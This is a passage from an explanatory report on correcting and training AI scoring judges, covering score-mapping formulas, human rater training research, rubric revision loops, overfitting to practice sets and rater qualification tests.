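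Isotonic regression also allows a curve. It picks the curve closest to the paired human scores from all those that never fall as the judge's score rises. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) used it to correct three AI judges that had scored diagnoses more strictly than expert panels. The researchers used 330 panel scores to fit a separate curve for each judge on each of four qualities. Afterwards the judges agreed with each other much more, but this doesn't show that their judgment improved, because fitting all three to the same panel scores tends to bring their scores closer together.

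### One score, three answers

Suppose people give a set of essays an average of 600 points out of 1,000, with a standard deviation of 180. A judge gives the same essays an average of 450, with a standard deviation of 120, and the correlation between the two sets of scores is 0.5. The judge then gives a new essay 510.

The essay is 60 points above the judge's average. A mean offset adds those 60 points to the human average of 600, giving 660. Linear equating adds 90 points, giving 690, because 60 points is half of the judge's standard deviation and 90 is half of the human one. Regression adds only half of the 90 points, giving 645, because human raters on average find the essays this judge rates highly less exceptional than the judge does.

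The same figures also show how each formula would perform over many such essays. The typical error is again the root-mean-square error, and the QWK comes from Uto's approximation.

| Mapping | Score for a raw 510 | Standard deviation | Typical error | QWK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 510 | 120 | 218 | 0.31 |
| Mean offset | 660 | 120 | 159 | 0.46 |
| Linear equating | 690 | 180 | 180 | 0.50 |
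| Regression | 645 | 90 | 156 | 0.40 |

Linear equating has the highest QWK and regression the smallest typical error, so which method looks best can depend on the measure. The typical error is $\sigma_h\sqrt{1-r^2}$ for regression and $\sigma_h\sqrt{2(1-r)}$ for linear equating. With a correlation of 0.5, linear equating is no more accurate for individual essays than a rule that gives every essay 600. In *Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge*, Morandi (2026) uses a similar rule to show that one measure isn't enough, because always giving the average reproduces the average perfectly but gives no information about any particular response.

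Regression suits a developer who wants the best estimate of the score people would give one essay. It is a poor way to report a whole group's results, because the predicted scores in this example have half the spread of the human scores, and almost no essay would get a very high or very low score. It can also understate differences between groups, because the formula pulls each group's average toward 600 even though random errors in individual scores largely cancel out in that average.

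Linear equating and equipercentile mapping are better for reporting how many responses reach each level or for putting several judges on one scale. A mean offset is reasonable when the anchor set is small or only the group's average matters.

Straight lines can also produce impossible scores, as Livingston notes of linear equating. In the example, it would turn a raw 750 into 1,050. In *Small-Sample Equating by the Circle-Arc Method*, Livingston and Kim (2008) suggest a curve for small samples that avoids this problem. They fix the curve's two ends in advance, for instance at the lowest and highest possible scores, and use the data only to find a point in the middle. In preliminary results with test takers, the method did better than mean equating.

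### Correcting the judges in the essay audit

Sunkavalli tried several corrections on the Portuguese essays from the audit of 12 judges, in an experiment that wasn't part of the preregistered plan. Each of the 200 trials drew anchor essays at random, fitted the correction and applied it to 400 other essays. The errors below are averages over the 12 judges.

| Correction | Anchor essays | Typical error, in points |
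|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 191 |
| Mean offset | 10 | 167 |
| Mean offset | 30 | 162 |
| Mean offset | 100 | 160 |
| Linear equating | 100 | 154 |
| Equipercentile | 100 | 178 |

Estimating the offset from ten essays gave most of its benefit, and another 90 essays removed only seven more points. The offset is an average of differences, so its estimate quickly becomes precise as essays are added. With $n$ essays, the error is about $\sqrt{1+1/n}$ times what a perfectly known offset would leave, which is 1.05 times for 10 essays and 1.005 times for 100. The remaining error comes from disagreement about individual essays, which more anchors can't reduce.

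The result labeled linear equating probably comes from regression. The human scores had a standard deviation of about 180, and the judges' average correlation with them was about 0.515, so the error formulas give about 154 for regression and 177 for linear equating. With a correlation this low, any mapping that reproduces the full human spread would have an error of about 177. That could explain the equipercentile result of 178, which Sunkavalli attributes to overfitting, meaning that the curve followed chance features of the anchor essays. The six-point advantage over the offset is also uncertain, because the results varied by more than that between trials.

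Giving every essay the human average would have produced a typical error of about 180 points. The uncorrected judges did worse, and the best correction did only about 26 points better than that average. Some of the remaining error probably comes from noise in the practice websites' scores.

#### Errors at a pass mark

A correction can matter more when a score decides whether someone passes. Sunkavalli set a pass mark of 600 and looked at Amazon's Nova Lite, which scored an average of 148 points below the human scores. A wrongful fail is an essay that passes by the human score but fails by the judge's, and a wrongful pass is the reverse. The percentages are shares of all essays, with 100 anchors for each correction:

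| Correction | Wrongful fails | Wrongful passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56% | 1% | 57% |
| Mean offset | 10% | 16% | 26% |
| Linear equating | 10% | 16% | 26% |
| Equipercentile | 14% | 14% | 28% |

The offset prevented most wrongful fails but raised wrongful passes from 1% to 16%. It still put more than a quarter of the essays on the wrong side of the pass mark. Equipercentile mapping misclassified slightly more essays, but its wrongful passes and wrongful fails balanced, so the pass rate matched the human one. It would therefore be better for reporting a school's pass rate, but slightly worse for deciding which students pass.

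Trained raters can do much better than the uncorrected judges. Sunkavalli used one trained rater's scores as the reference for a set of English essays with a pass mark of 4 out of 6. The other trained rater wrongly failed 4% of all essays, while the AI judges wrongly failed between 11% and 86%, with a median of 66%.

### Matching the whole distribution

Züfle, Schmidtová and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLM Judges for Human and AI Conversations*, wanted scores from different judges to be comparable. Their judges rated recorded conversations between strangers, and the human scores came from surveys in which the speakers described how well their own conversation had gone. The study measured the earth mover's distance, which is the average distance that scores have to move to turn one distribution into another. These are the distances between the judges' scores and the human scores, using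 randomly chosen anchors:

| Mapping | 8 anchors | 32 anchors | 128 anchors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Regression | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.73 |
| Linear equating | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.45 |
| Line fitted to minimize the distance | 0.70 | 0.48 | 0.42 |

Regression didn't help, even with 128 anchors. The judges' rank correlations with the human scores were at most 0.32, and with correlations that low, regression compresses nearly all scores into a narrow band. Züfle and colleagues recommend linear equating with 32 anchors. They also searched 1,000 random anchor sets for one that worked well with other judges. With eight anchors, the selected set reduced the distance for linear equating from 0.64 to 0.49, but with 128 anchors, selection made almost no difference.

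#### Streaming quantile matching

Equipercentile mapping can begin before the anchor set is complete. In *Quantiles, Not Points*, a study from the freelancing company Upwork, Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026) tested a version called streaming quantile matching, which updates after every new human score. On a five-point scale, it only needs counts of how often the judge and the human raters have given each score.

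Suppose the counts after 100 responses are as follows:

| Score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: share at or below this score | 10% | 40% | 80% | 95% | 100% |
| People: share at or below this score | 5% | 15% | 40% | 80% | 100% |
| The judge's score becomes | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 |

The judge gave 80% of the responses a 3 or less. People gave 80% of them a 4 or less, so the judge's 3 becomes a 4. This mapping makes the judge much less severe, but it also gives the judge's 4s and 5s the same final score, and no response can end up with a 1. Each new human score may shift the mapping slightly, so the same raw score could later become a different final score. A developer who needs comparable scores would have to freeze the mapping.

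Subasic and colleagues compared 17 methods on five sets of responses, with GPT-5, Kimi K3 and two smaller models as judges. They kept 30% of the data for testing. The table shows median results for three methods. The figures for uncorrected judges are calculated from the improvements the study reports.

| Mapping | Average absolute error | Earth mover's distance | Exact agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
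| None | 0.77 | 0.36 | 42% |
| Streaming quantile matching | 0.53 | 0.26 | 55% |
| Linear regression | 0.55 | 0.36 | 56% |
| Isotonic regression | 0.57 | 0.40 | 57% |

Streaming quantile matching ranked first overall, mainly because it reproduced the human distribution much better, which is what it is designed to do. For individual responses, it had a slightly smaller error than regression but matched the exact human score slightly less often.

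In Sunkavalli's experiment, by contrast, equipercentile mapping did worse than a simple offset. The two studies measured error differently. Sunkavalli squared each miss, which heavily penalizes the large errors that come with a wide spread, while Subasic and colleagues used the plain average. A five-point scale also has only a few boundaries to estimate, whereas Sunkavalli had 100 essays to map a 1,000-point scale.

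More anchors brought only small gains in the Upwork study too. For methods that fit all their anchors at once, a tenfold increase reduced the average error by 4.3%. The type of task mattered more. Errors stayed high with every method on the BiGGen Bench benchmark, where each question has its own rubric. A judge may be severe under one rubric and lenient under another, and a single formula for both can correct only its average severity.

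A larger anchor set helps more if the judge's error follows a curve. Morandi compared a straight line with a small neural network that can learn curves. With 100 anchors, the two had about the same average error, and the line reproduced the score distribution better. With 1,500, the network's average error was 0.320 points on a five-point scale, and the line's was 0.359. But Morandi simulated the judge by adding a curved distortion to GPT-4 scores, so the experiment contained no human scores and favored a method that can fit curves. The experiment shows that a straight line soon stops improving as anchors are added, but it doesn't measure how curved real judges' errors are.

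### What the anchor set has to match

Livingston's booklet explains that an equating formula holds only for the population that supplied the data. An AI judge's mapping likewise depends on the kind of response, the rubric and the model version, so a developer has to refit it when any of them changes.

An offset that works well under one rubric format can leave a large error under another, even when the essays are the same. In one of Sunkavalli's tests, the judges gave the Portuguese essays a single overall score instead of five separate ones. Severity changed by −0.79 to +0.41 human standard deviations, depending on the judge. The largest change would be about 140 points on the 1,000-point scale.

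The mapping also copies the severity of whoever scored the anchor set. Singh, Purwar and Srivastava (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge for Voice-Agent Evaluation*, had three people count how many turns a telephone assistant needed to recover from an error. For one group of telecom conversations, their averages were 1.3, 2.0 and 4.9. A correction fitted to one of these raters would be very different from one fitted to another. Singh and colleagues conclude that, in such cases, the instructions for human raters need to be improved before a correction can help.

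### Responses in the wrong order

All the formulas so far convert one score into another, and a higher raw score never becomes a lower final score, so they can't put wrongly ordered responses right. (Regression is an exception if the anchor set happens to show a negative correlation, in which case it reverses the whole order.)

In the earlier example of the uneven judge, people gave the five responses 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, and the judge gave them 3, 2, 4, 6 and 5. Isotonic regression would change the judge's scores to 2.5, 2.5, 4, 5.5 and 5.5. This halves the typical error, from 0.89 to 0.45, but it does so by turning each wrongly ordered pair into a tie, so the scores no longer distinguish the responses in either pair.

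Experiments with real judges confirm that mapping has little effect on how they rank responses. In Subasic and colleagues' study, the median rank correlation between judges and people was 0.494 both before and after correction. When Mukherjee and colleagues mapped their judges' scores on the Indian-language answers onto the human distribution, the correlations changed by less than 0.01. Because the ranking barely changes, a developer who uses a judge to pick the best of several responses will normally pick the same one after mapping, and training a model on the mapped scores still rewards whatever the judge overrates.

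Judges can therefore have similar score distributions and still judge poorly. Züfle and colleagues fitted mappings on conversations between strangers and applied them to 200 calls about flight bookings. Linear equating reduced the average distance between the judges' score distributions for overall success from 1.44 to 0.29. But when the judges had to identify which of two calls had completed the task better, none beat a rule that always picked the shorter call, which was right 65.0% of the time. Human raters agreed with the majority of the other raters 84.2% of the time.

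Linear equating does not reveal this problem. Its slope is the ratio of two standard deviations, so it is positive even if the judge scores at random. A regression slope, by contrast, shrinks as the correlation falls. Morandi suggests treating a slope below about 0.3 as a sign that the judge hardly follows human scores and that no correction will fix this. The slope also depends on how spread out each set of scores is, so the correlation itself is a clearer test.

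#### Using more than one score

A formula can improve the ranking of responses if it uses more information than a single score. *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (Hong, Yao and colleagues, 2026) turns the rubric into a fixed checklist and has the judge mark each item as absent, partly present or clearly present, with evidence from the text. These marks produce a score for each quality in the rubric. A form of regression, fitted to human-scored responses, then combines these scores with other signals from the judge, and an equipercentile step maps the result onto the human scale. If human raters care more about evidence than grammar, the regression can give evidence more weight and move one essay ahead of another.

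On school essays from ASAP 2.0, with GPT-4o mini as the judge and 200 human-scored anchors, the full method reached a QWK of 0.71, compared with 0.46 for the same model with an ordinary prompt. When Hong and colleagues applied their regression and equipercentile steps to the ordinary judge's single score, its QWK rose to 0.54. Mapping alone therefore produced about a third of the improvement, and the rest depended on the more detailed judgments.

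The gain of 0.08 from mapping alone is smaller than the 0.15 that Idowu and Almasoud obtained by putting 12 scored essays in GPT-5.1's prompt. The two studies used different models and test essays, so the comparison is only weak evidence that scored examples can do more than correct the scale.

Combining several signals may also take more anchors than correcting a single score. When GPT-4o mini graded summaries with 100 anchors, the full method reached a QWK of 0.34, compared with 0.37 for the ordinary judge after the same mapping. With 200 anchors, the full method reached 0.40 and the ordinary judge stayed at 0.37. Both differences are only about as large as the uncertainty in each figure, which is about 0.03.

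## Practice rounds, feedback and revised scoring instructions

A formula can correct a judge's severity, but it can't change how the judge reads a response. The uneven judge from the earlier example needs to read differently because it puts responses in the wrong order. Testing organizations try to change how their raters read with practice rounds and feedback. Research on human raters shows which parts of this training improve accuracy, although much of that research comes from workplace psychology, where people rate employees instead of essays.

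### Frame-of-reference training

Most published descriptions of training for essay raters fit a model called frame-of-reference training, which teaches raters a shared standard for each quality they score. According to *Teaching raters to see*, an article on assessing health professionals, raters in this training usually compare examples of different levels of performance, score practice cases, receive feedback on their scores and discuss their reasons. NAEP's anchor papers and practice sets follow the same pattern.

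The method replaced rater error training, which taught raters to avoid suspicious patterns in their scores, such as too many high ratings (leniency) or the same rating for every quality (halo). Raczynski (2014), a dissertation on training essay raters, reviews the experiments behind the change. In 1980, Bernardin and Pence randomly assigned 72 students to error training, no training, or an early form of frame-of-reference training. The students then rated two instructors on 13 qualities. Error training reduced leniency and halo but made ratings less accurate than those of untrained students.

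A rater who has learned that identical scores look suspicious may vary them even for someone who is equally good at everything. This makes the scores look better but no more accurate. Telling an AI judge to use the whole scale carries the same risk.

In 1984, Pulakos compared four groups of students, 108 in all, who received frame-of-reference training, error training, both or neither. They watched five videos of managers talking to employees and rated the managers. Frame-of-reference training alone brought the ratings closest to those of experts, and error training alone left them furthest away.

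Woehr and Huffcutt combined 29 studies of rater training in a 1994 meta-analysis. As Raczynski reports, they found that frame-of-reference training had a large positive effect on accuracy. Psychologists often express such effects as $d$, the difference between the trained and untrained averages in standard deviations, and by convention call an effect of about 0.8 large. For comparison, the same meta-analysis put the effect of observation training, which teaches raters to notice and remember what someone did, at 0.77 for rating accuracy and 0.49 for accuracy of observation, according to *Does effectiveness in performance appraisal improve with rater training?*

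*Rater training revisited*, another meta-analysis, by Roch, Woehr and colleagues (2012), included more than four times as many studies and confirmed that frame-of-reference training works. The size of the benefit depended on how researchers measured accuracy. One of the measures that improved most was Borman's differential accuracy, which is based on the correlation between a rater's scores and expert scores for each quality. Correlation ignores how severe a rater is, so the training seems especially good at improving how raters rank people, which a score mapping can't do.

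Training may improve raters' consistency more than it reduces differences in their severity. Raczynski describes a 1998 study by Weigle in which 16 essay raters scored the same kind of work before and after training. They became more consistent with themselves, but some were still harsher than others.

### Practice and feedback

Frame-of-reference training combines several activities, so its overall effect doesn't show which of them helps. *Rater training*, a study in the *International Journal of Selection and Assessment*, tested them separately. Repeated practice ratings improved accuracy, and feedback on those ratings improved it further. Teaching raters the content of the standards increased their agreement with each other but didn't make them more accurate than a control group. Measuring only agreement would have made those lessons look successful.

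Feedback takes work to prepare, and raters rarely get it immediately in live scoring. *Effect of Immediate Elaborated Feedback on Rater Accuracy* (Attali, 2020) proposes a less laborious way to produce it. Software picks some responses and collects scores and explanations for them from a group of raters during normal work. The remaining raters then score the same responses and immediately see a summary of what the group decided.

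Attali tested frequent feedback in two experiments with newly trained raters. Some raters received no feedback, while others received it on about a quarter of the responses they scored, either as a written explanation of the correct score or as a form listing the response's strengths and weaknesses. Feedback improved accuracy, and the form worked at least as well as the written explanation. In the proposed system, however, the "correct" score comes from other raters, so if they share a misunderstanding, the feedback will spread it to everyone else.

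A short practice session may be enough to train some people. In *A comparison of newly-trained and experienced raters on a standardized writing assessment* (Attali, 2016), people with little or no experience scored 20 essays and saw the correct score after each one. The 14 who reached a required level of accuracy then scored other essays, and their scores were similar in average, spread and reliability to those of 16 highly experienced raters.

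The experiment shows that a short session of 20 essays can produce usable raters, but not how much of the result came from practice and how much from selection. The session was also a test, and people who failed it weren't part of the comparison. Some of the 14 may have been accurate from the start.

Practice also helps the people who supply human scores for AI research, though the evidence is weaker. In *Towards Understanding and Measuring COGNITIVE ATROPHY in LLM Behaviour* (2026), seven people reviewed language models' behavior in two rounds and received feedback after the first. Six moved 0.8 to 7.8 percentage points closer to the agreed answers. The seventh moved 0.9 points further away, and the researchers dropped that reviewer. Each percentage comes from about 400 judgments, so a change of up to about six points could be chance, and only two reviewers clearly improved by more than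 that. All seven took part in both rounds, so growing familiarity with the task could also explain the gains.

#### Training alone or in a group

Group discussion is the most expensive part of a practice round, and it may not be necessary. Raczynski randomly assigned 66 raters at the Georgia Center for Assessment to six groups of 11. Three groups discussed the training essays together. Raters in the other three studied similar material alone and met individually with a trainer. Every rater then scored 50 essays by tenth graders, rating ideas, organization, style and conventions from 1 to 5.

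Raters trained without group discussion were as accurate as those trained with it, although Raczynski had expected discussion to improve accuracy. More than 99% of the scores were within a point of the experts' agreed scores, so the analysis counted only exact matches. Every rater received training, so the experiment doesn't show how much either method added. It also doesn't show whether beginners need a group, because all the raters had worked on at least one earlier scoring project.

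In a smaller study of 16 raters by Knoch, Read and von Randow in 2007, which Raczynski also reviews, self-paced online training did more than group training to reduce differences in severity, but less to reduce the halo effect. The researchers didn't assign the raters at random, so the two groups may have differed from the start.

These results are encouraging for AI judges because a developer can easily give a model practice responses and the correct scores, though a discussion among colleagues is harder to reproduce. The difficulty is getting the model to retain what it learns from practice.

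### What a model keeps from a practice round

A language model's behavior depends on its weights, the numbers set during training, and on the text in its prompt. Human raters remember a practice round, but scoring practice essays doesn't change a model's weights. If a developer tells the model that its last score was too low, the correction can influence later scores only while it remains in the prompt. To make it permanent, the developer has to revise the instructions, add examples or fine-tune the weights. Fine-tuning requires far more human scores than the other two methods.

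*I code or AI code* (2026), a study of classroom observation, gave people and an AI rater similar practice. The human raters took a two-day course, then scored two sets of five samples, with individual feedback and a group discussion after each set. The AI rater received the observation manual and two cases with human scores and notes. It then scored two transcripts and received their human scores and notes as feedback. The researchers repeated this four times, using 16 transcripts in all. Unlike the human raters, the AI rater would lose what it had learned if it started a new conversation with only the manual.

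Researchers also call a prompt "training" when it includes no practice. Song and colleagues report that their data collection and AI training took about 18 months, but the training consisted of giving each model a document with the task, the rubric and sample responses at each score level. The document also contained specific rules, such as giving 3 points to a story that covered only three of the task's four pictures, however good the Chinese was. But the published document for that story task describes each score level with criteria written for an e-mail. Experienced human raters would probably have noticed this quickly in a practice round.

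The AI raters in that study were less reliable than the human ones, with an estimated reliability of 0.71 compared with 0.81 when two raters scored two tasks of each type. *Comparison of Scoring Rationales Between Large Language Models and Human Raters* (Hua, Jiao and Song, 2025), a companion study of 30 e-mails from the same students, found large differences between models that had received the same type of preparation. GPT-4o reached a QWK of 0.86 with one human rater and 0.90 with the other, close to the 0.87 between the two people. Gemini 1.5 reached only 0.44 and 0.46. Neither study tested the models without the prepared material, so it is unclear how much the preparation helped.

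### Better instructions before the first round

A developer can improve a judge's instructions without a practice round. In *Using Evidence-Centered Design to Guide Prompt Engineering in Measurement*, Xiong, Tang and colleagues (2026) wrote scoring prompts based on evidence-centered design, a method from test development. In this method, test designers state in advance what a score should show and which features of a response count as evidence for it. In their prompts, the researchers defined the skill, described the task, explained how evidence leads to a score and instructed the judge to check for other explanations, such as copying.

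Examples in ordinary prompts show only a response and its score. The evidence-centered prompt has five examples, one for each score from 0 to 4, and each adds a note on the evidence in the response and how the rubric applies to it. These notes are similar to the annotations on NAEP's anchor papers and to the structured feedback that helped Attali's raters.

The study used one open model, GPT-OSS-120B, to score 500 stories from each of three school grades. All the prompts included the rubric. The table shows QWK with the human scores:

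| Prompt | Grade 6 | Grade 7 | Grade 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no examples | 0.626 | 0.635 | 0.639 |
| Evidence-centered, no examples | 0.679 | 0.727 | 0.706 |
| Ordinary, with scored examples | 0.700 | 0.691 | 0.710 |
| Evidence-centered, with explained examples | 0.814 | 0.845 | 0.886 |
| Two human raters | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.95 |

Evidence-centered instructions added 0.05 to 0.09 without examples and 0.11 to 0.18 with them. The explanations probably account for much of the extra gain, but the rest of the prompt changed too, so the experiment doesn't isolate their effect. Even with the best prompt, agreement remained well below that between two people.

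Asking the judge to reason step by step before scoring didn't make up for vague instructions. With an ordinary prompt, step-by-step reasoning lowered QWK to between 0.50 and 0.55, and the judge gave 59% of the stories a 2, compared with 20% for the human raters.

#### A separate call for each quality

Scoring each quality in a separate request can reduce halo. When a judge scores five qualities in one request, it writes the scores one after another, and each score can influence the next. After the main audit, Sunkavalli tested separate requests with 3,750 new requests to six inexpensive judges, enough for each to score 125 Portuguese essays once on each of the five competencies. The median halo measure fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and five of the six judges showed less halo.

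Some halo remained, probably because the judge still reads the whole essay each time. This test wasn't part of the preregistered plan, and less halo doesn't necessarily mean more accurate scores. Bernardin and Pence's error-trained students also showed less halo, but their ratings were less accurate. In Idowu and Almasoud's experiment, separate prompts for content, structure and language barely improved agreement on the final score when the judge had no examples. Separate calls make the most sense when students or developers will use the individual scores, and each additional quality adds the cost of another request.

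### Revising the instructions from disagreements

The closest AI counterpart to a full practice round is a loop of scoring and revision. The judge scores some practice responses, and a person or another model compares the results with human scores, looks for the reasons behind the disagreements, and revises the instructions. The judge then tries again. Before anyone relies on the new instructions, the judge has to use them to score responses that played no part in the revision.

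In *Automated Refinement of Essay Scoring Rubrics for Language Models via Reflect-and-Revise*, Harada, Yoshida and colleagues (2025) automated the whole loop. A model scored ten essays and explained each score. It then received its explanations alongside the human scores and wrote a new rubric intended to correct its errors. If the new rubric produced a higher QWK on a separate set of 100 essays, it replaced the old one. After ten rounds, the researchers tested the final rubric on essays the loop had not used.

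They ran the loop with five models on one ASAP writing task and on TOEFL11, a collection of essays by English learners. Revision improved agreement for four of the five models on ASAP and for two of the five on TOEFL11. The largest gains in QWK were 0.47 and 0.19. The study also compared three starting rubrics:

| Starting rubric | ASAP, original | ASAP, revised | TOEFL11, original | TOEFL11, revised |
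|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official rubric | 0.26 | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Simplified official rubric | 0.33 | 0.41 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| One sentence naming the scale | 0.17 | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

The best results on both collections came from a single sentence that told the model only to rate the content from 1 to 6. The model had to work out everything else from the human scores. On TOEFL11, revising the official rubric reduced agreement slightly. A carefully written human rubric may be harder to improve, or it may lead the model to make only small changes.

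The revised rubrics contained more emphasis, a summary table and explicit rules linking particular features to particular scores. Such rules can make a judge more consistent, but they can also lead it to score something easier to spot instead of the quality the test is meant to measure, as in the earlier example of counting details.

With the revised rubrics in the table, the ASAP scores were still far below the common acceptance threshold of 0.70. Some of the gains may come from correcting severity, which needs only a simple offset. Harada and colleagues used 200 human scores for each revision but didn't compare the new rubrics with an offset fitted to the same scores.

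#### Which disagreements to learn from

An AI judge can disagree with one human score without being wrong. In *A Multi-Instance LLM Framework for Rating the Quality of Surgical Feedback* (2026), two people with surgical knowledge scored 30 pieces of feedback without seeing the judge's scores. The researchers added a case to the rubric as an example only if both people independently gave the same score and it differed from the judge's. This excludes most cases in which one person was careless or unusually severe.

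The reason for a disagreement also matters. *Feedback-to-Rubrics* (2026) describes a loop in which a model learns an expert's criteria from comments on a document. The revising model sees the predicted comment, the expert's actual comment and the criteria behind the prediction. It then decides whether a criterion was missing, too broad, redundant or unclear about when it applies. A score alone wouldn't give it enough information to tell which of these problems to fix.

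Some developers revise a rubric without human scores, changing it wherever several AI judges disagree. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, tested this with five judges from three providers on summaries, medical answers and chatbot conversations. They split each rubric into smaller criteria, found the ones that caused the most disagreement and had a model rewrite them. The revisions could make the judges agree more with each other, but had no detectable effect on their agreement with experts. The difference in Kendall's tau, a rank correlation, was −0.007, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.037 to 0.021. On two of the three datasets, agreement among the judges also didn't rise enough to meet the study's preset standard.

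Similarly, human raters who learned the content of the standards agreed with each other more but did not become more accurate. Clearer wording can lead every judge to the same interpretation, but only human scores can show whether it is the intended one.

Human scores can change during the process too. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar et al., 2024) reports that people need criteria to grade AI responses, but also discover and change their criteria while grading. If the criteria change halfway through a practice set, the early and late scores reflect different standards, and the loop will adjust the instructions toward both. Graders can avoid this by settling the criteria on a small set first and then rescoring the early responses, much as NAEP revises its scoring guides after a pilot test and rarely changes them later.

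### Overfitting to the practice set

Revised instructions can make an AI judge more accurate on the practice responses without making it more accurate on new ones, a problem called overfitting. Suppose three of the ten practice essays begin with a question and all three earned a 5. A model revising the rubric might add a rule that an opening question deserves a 5. The rule fits the practice essays, but the pattern may not hold in the next thousand.

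Trying many versions causes a similar problem even if every version is sensible. For example, a developer might test ten prompts on 20 essays and keep the best one, although all ten would match the human score on 60% of essays in the long run. If their results vary independently, there is about a 74% chance that at least one prompt matches on 15 or more of the essays, which would make it look at least 15 percentage points better than it is. With 100 essays, the best prompt would still look about 7 or 8 points too good on average. In practice the prompts score the same essays, so their results tend to rise and fall together and the error is smaller.

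A held-out set, which nobody uses to write or choose the instructions, exposes both problems. The false rule about opening questions won't help on new essays, and the lucky prompt will fall back to about 60%. Harada and colleagues therefore needed one set of essays to find mistakes, a second to choose between rubrics, and a third to measure the result. The winning rubric's score on the second set was too optimistic to report because they had used that set to choose it.

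The held-out set also has to be large enough. *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) had only 30 human-scored samples. A program drew examples for the judge's prompt from 20 of them, and agreement on the other ten rose from 0.80 to 0.86. Scores could be 0, 0.5 or 1, so the gain amounts to only about one fewer half-point disagreement for each quality.

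In the same study, the judge's disagreements on completeness fell from seven to five and its average error from −0.12 to −0.08. Those averages are consistent with a total of 30 samples, so they probably include the 20 that supplied the examples. A judge is likely to match the human score for a response if that score is already in its prompt.

#### When the responses change

A prompt can pass a held-out test and still fail later, because the held-out responses usually come from the same source as the practice ones. In *PromptOps*, Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues (2026) examined this using conversations between online shoppers and a chatbot. People had rated the chatbot's behavior for bias, toxicity and personalization. A judge scored 500 conversation turns in sequence, and a stronger model could revise the judge's prompt at six points. After turn 214, the researchers abruptly changed the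 mix of high and low human scores.

They compared ways of revising the prompt. In one, the stronger model wrote 12 new rubrics and kept the best rubric among these and the current one. In another, a program searched for the most useful set of scored examples. The table shows how much each method reduced the average error compared with the original prompt, in the streams where the change had the clearest effect on rewritten rubrics. Negative numbers mean the revised prompt was worse.

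| Revision and judge | Before the change | Just after | After the next revision | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New rubric, GPT-5.4 nano | 58.0% | −12.1% | 10.8% | 24.9% |
| New rubric, Gemma 4 | 59.2% | −11.0% | 16.0% | 38.6% |
| New examples, GPT-5.4 nano | 10.5% | 5.1% | 9.3% | 10.9% |
| New examples, Gemma 4 | 39.7% | 39.5% | 33.8% | 32.1% |
| Revised prompt, then new examples, GPT-5.4 nano | 50.6% | 20.5% | 25.9% | 27.0% |

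Before the change, the new rubrics cut the error by more than half on conversations that the revising model hadn't seen, so they would have passed a test on an ordinary held-out set from that period. Just after the change, they did worse than the unrevised prompt. Kleinkop and colleagues think the rubrics had become too specialized for the earlier mix, but say their experiment doesn't prove it.

Choosing new examples gave smaller gains at first but held up better, especially with Gemma 4. Each figure is a median of only three runs, and the settings for each method differed between the two judges, so the results don't reliably rank the methods. They do suggest that a developer should test revised instructions on a different mix of responses as well as on unseen responses from the same mix.

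Revising the GPT judge's rubric whenever its recent errors became too large, instead of on a fixed schedule, reduced the average error over the whole stream from 0.53 to 0.47 points on a five-point scale. This method checked errors over the last 20 turns and needed more revisions. It also required a human score for every turn as soon as the judge had scored it, which wouldn't be available in everyday use.

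## Qualification tests and repeat checks

A judge that does well on one mix of responses can fail on another, so a developer has to check it before it starts scoring and again while it is in use. Testing organizations check human raters the same way, and several studies have measured how informative those checks are.

### What passing shows about a human rater

In *An Examination of the Link Between Rater Calibration Performance and Subsequent Scoring*, Ricker-Pedley (2011) had 45 raters take a 75-response test and then score 100 more responses to a retired GRE writing task. Raters who did better on the test also scored more accurately afterwards, and longer tests predicted later accuracy better. Even a 10-response test classified raters the same way as the 75-response test 87% of the time.

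The 87% is how often the short test agreed with the long one, so it doesn't show how well the short test predicts later scoring. It is also hard to interpret without knowing how many raters passed the long test. If 85% did, a short test that passed everyone would agree with it 85% of the time.

Ricker-Pedley also tried a stricter rule that failed any rater who gave a badly wrong score. Results under this rule correlated better with later accuracy, but short tests became much worse at classifying raters, probably because of luck. A rater who gives badly wrong scores to 2% of responses has an 18% chance of giving at least one in a 10-response test and a 78% chance in a 75-response test, so the same person would usually pass the short test and fail the long one.

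Qualification test results predicted accuracy in real scoring only slightly. *Rater characteristics, response content, and scoring contexts* (2022), a study from the scoring company Measurement Incorporated, analyzed 644,670 scores that 1,329 raters gave to validity responses during an American English test. The answers were short and scored from 0 to 2. To qualify, a rater had to match the experts on 70% of the responses in at least one of two sets of 10. A rater failed a set if any score in it was two points off.

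During live scoring, the raters' scores differed from the experts' by an average of about 0.16 points. Raters who scored 10 percentage points higher on the qualification test had an average error at most about 0.01 points smaller. Raters who had given a score two points off during qualification had an average error 0.02 points larger than similar raters who hadn't. Experience, education and a current teaching job made no detectable difference.

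The effect looks small partly because everyone in the data had passed, so the study can't show how accurate the rejected raters would have been. There was also little difference between raters to predict, since raters accounted for only 3% of the variation in accuracy, while the responses accounted for 22%. Some responses are hard for everyone to score, so a rater's test result depends partly on which responses the test includes.

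Choi and Wolfe (2020) found in *The Impact of Operational Scoring Experience and Additional Mentored Training* that extra training with a mentor raised new essay raters' accuracy by about 6% on the essays used to decide who could score, but by less on the essays used to monitor live scoring. The gain was smaller on the monitoring essays because raters who failed the qualifying essays didn't go on to live scoring.

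How often raters need to repeat a test is less certain. Wendler, Glazer and Cline (2019), in *Examining the Calibration Process for Raters of the GRE General Test*, had 46 experienced raters score up to 630 essays each. The effect of a qualifying session on the first day lasted for at least three days of scoring, and the researchers concluded that daily sessions may be unnecessary. They warn that the mix of scores in the study differed from what raters normally see. Beginners may also need more frequent checks than these experienced raters.

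### How long a test needs to be

Qualification tests for human raters are often no longer than two sets of 10 responses. According to *Rater Certification Tests* (Ricker-Pedley and Attali, 2019), cited in the 2022 study, such tests are generally unreliable, largely because they are so short.

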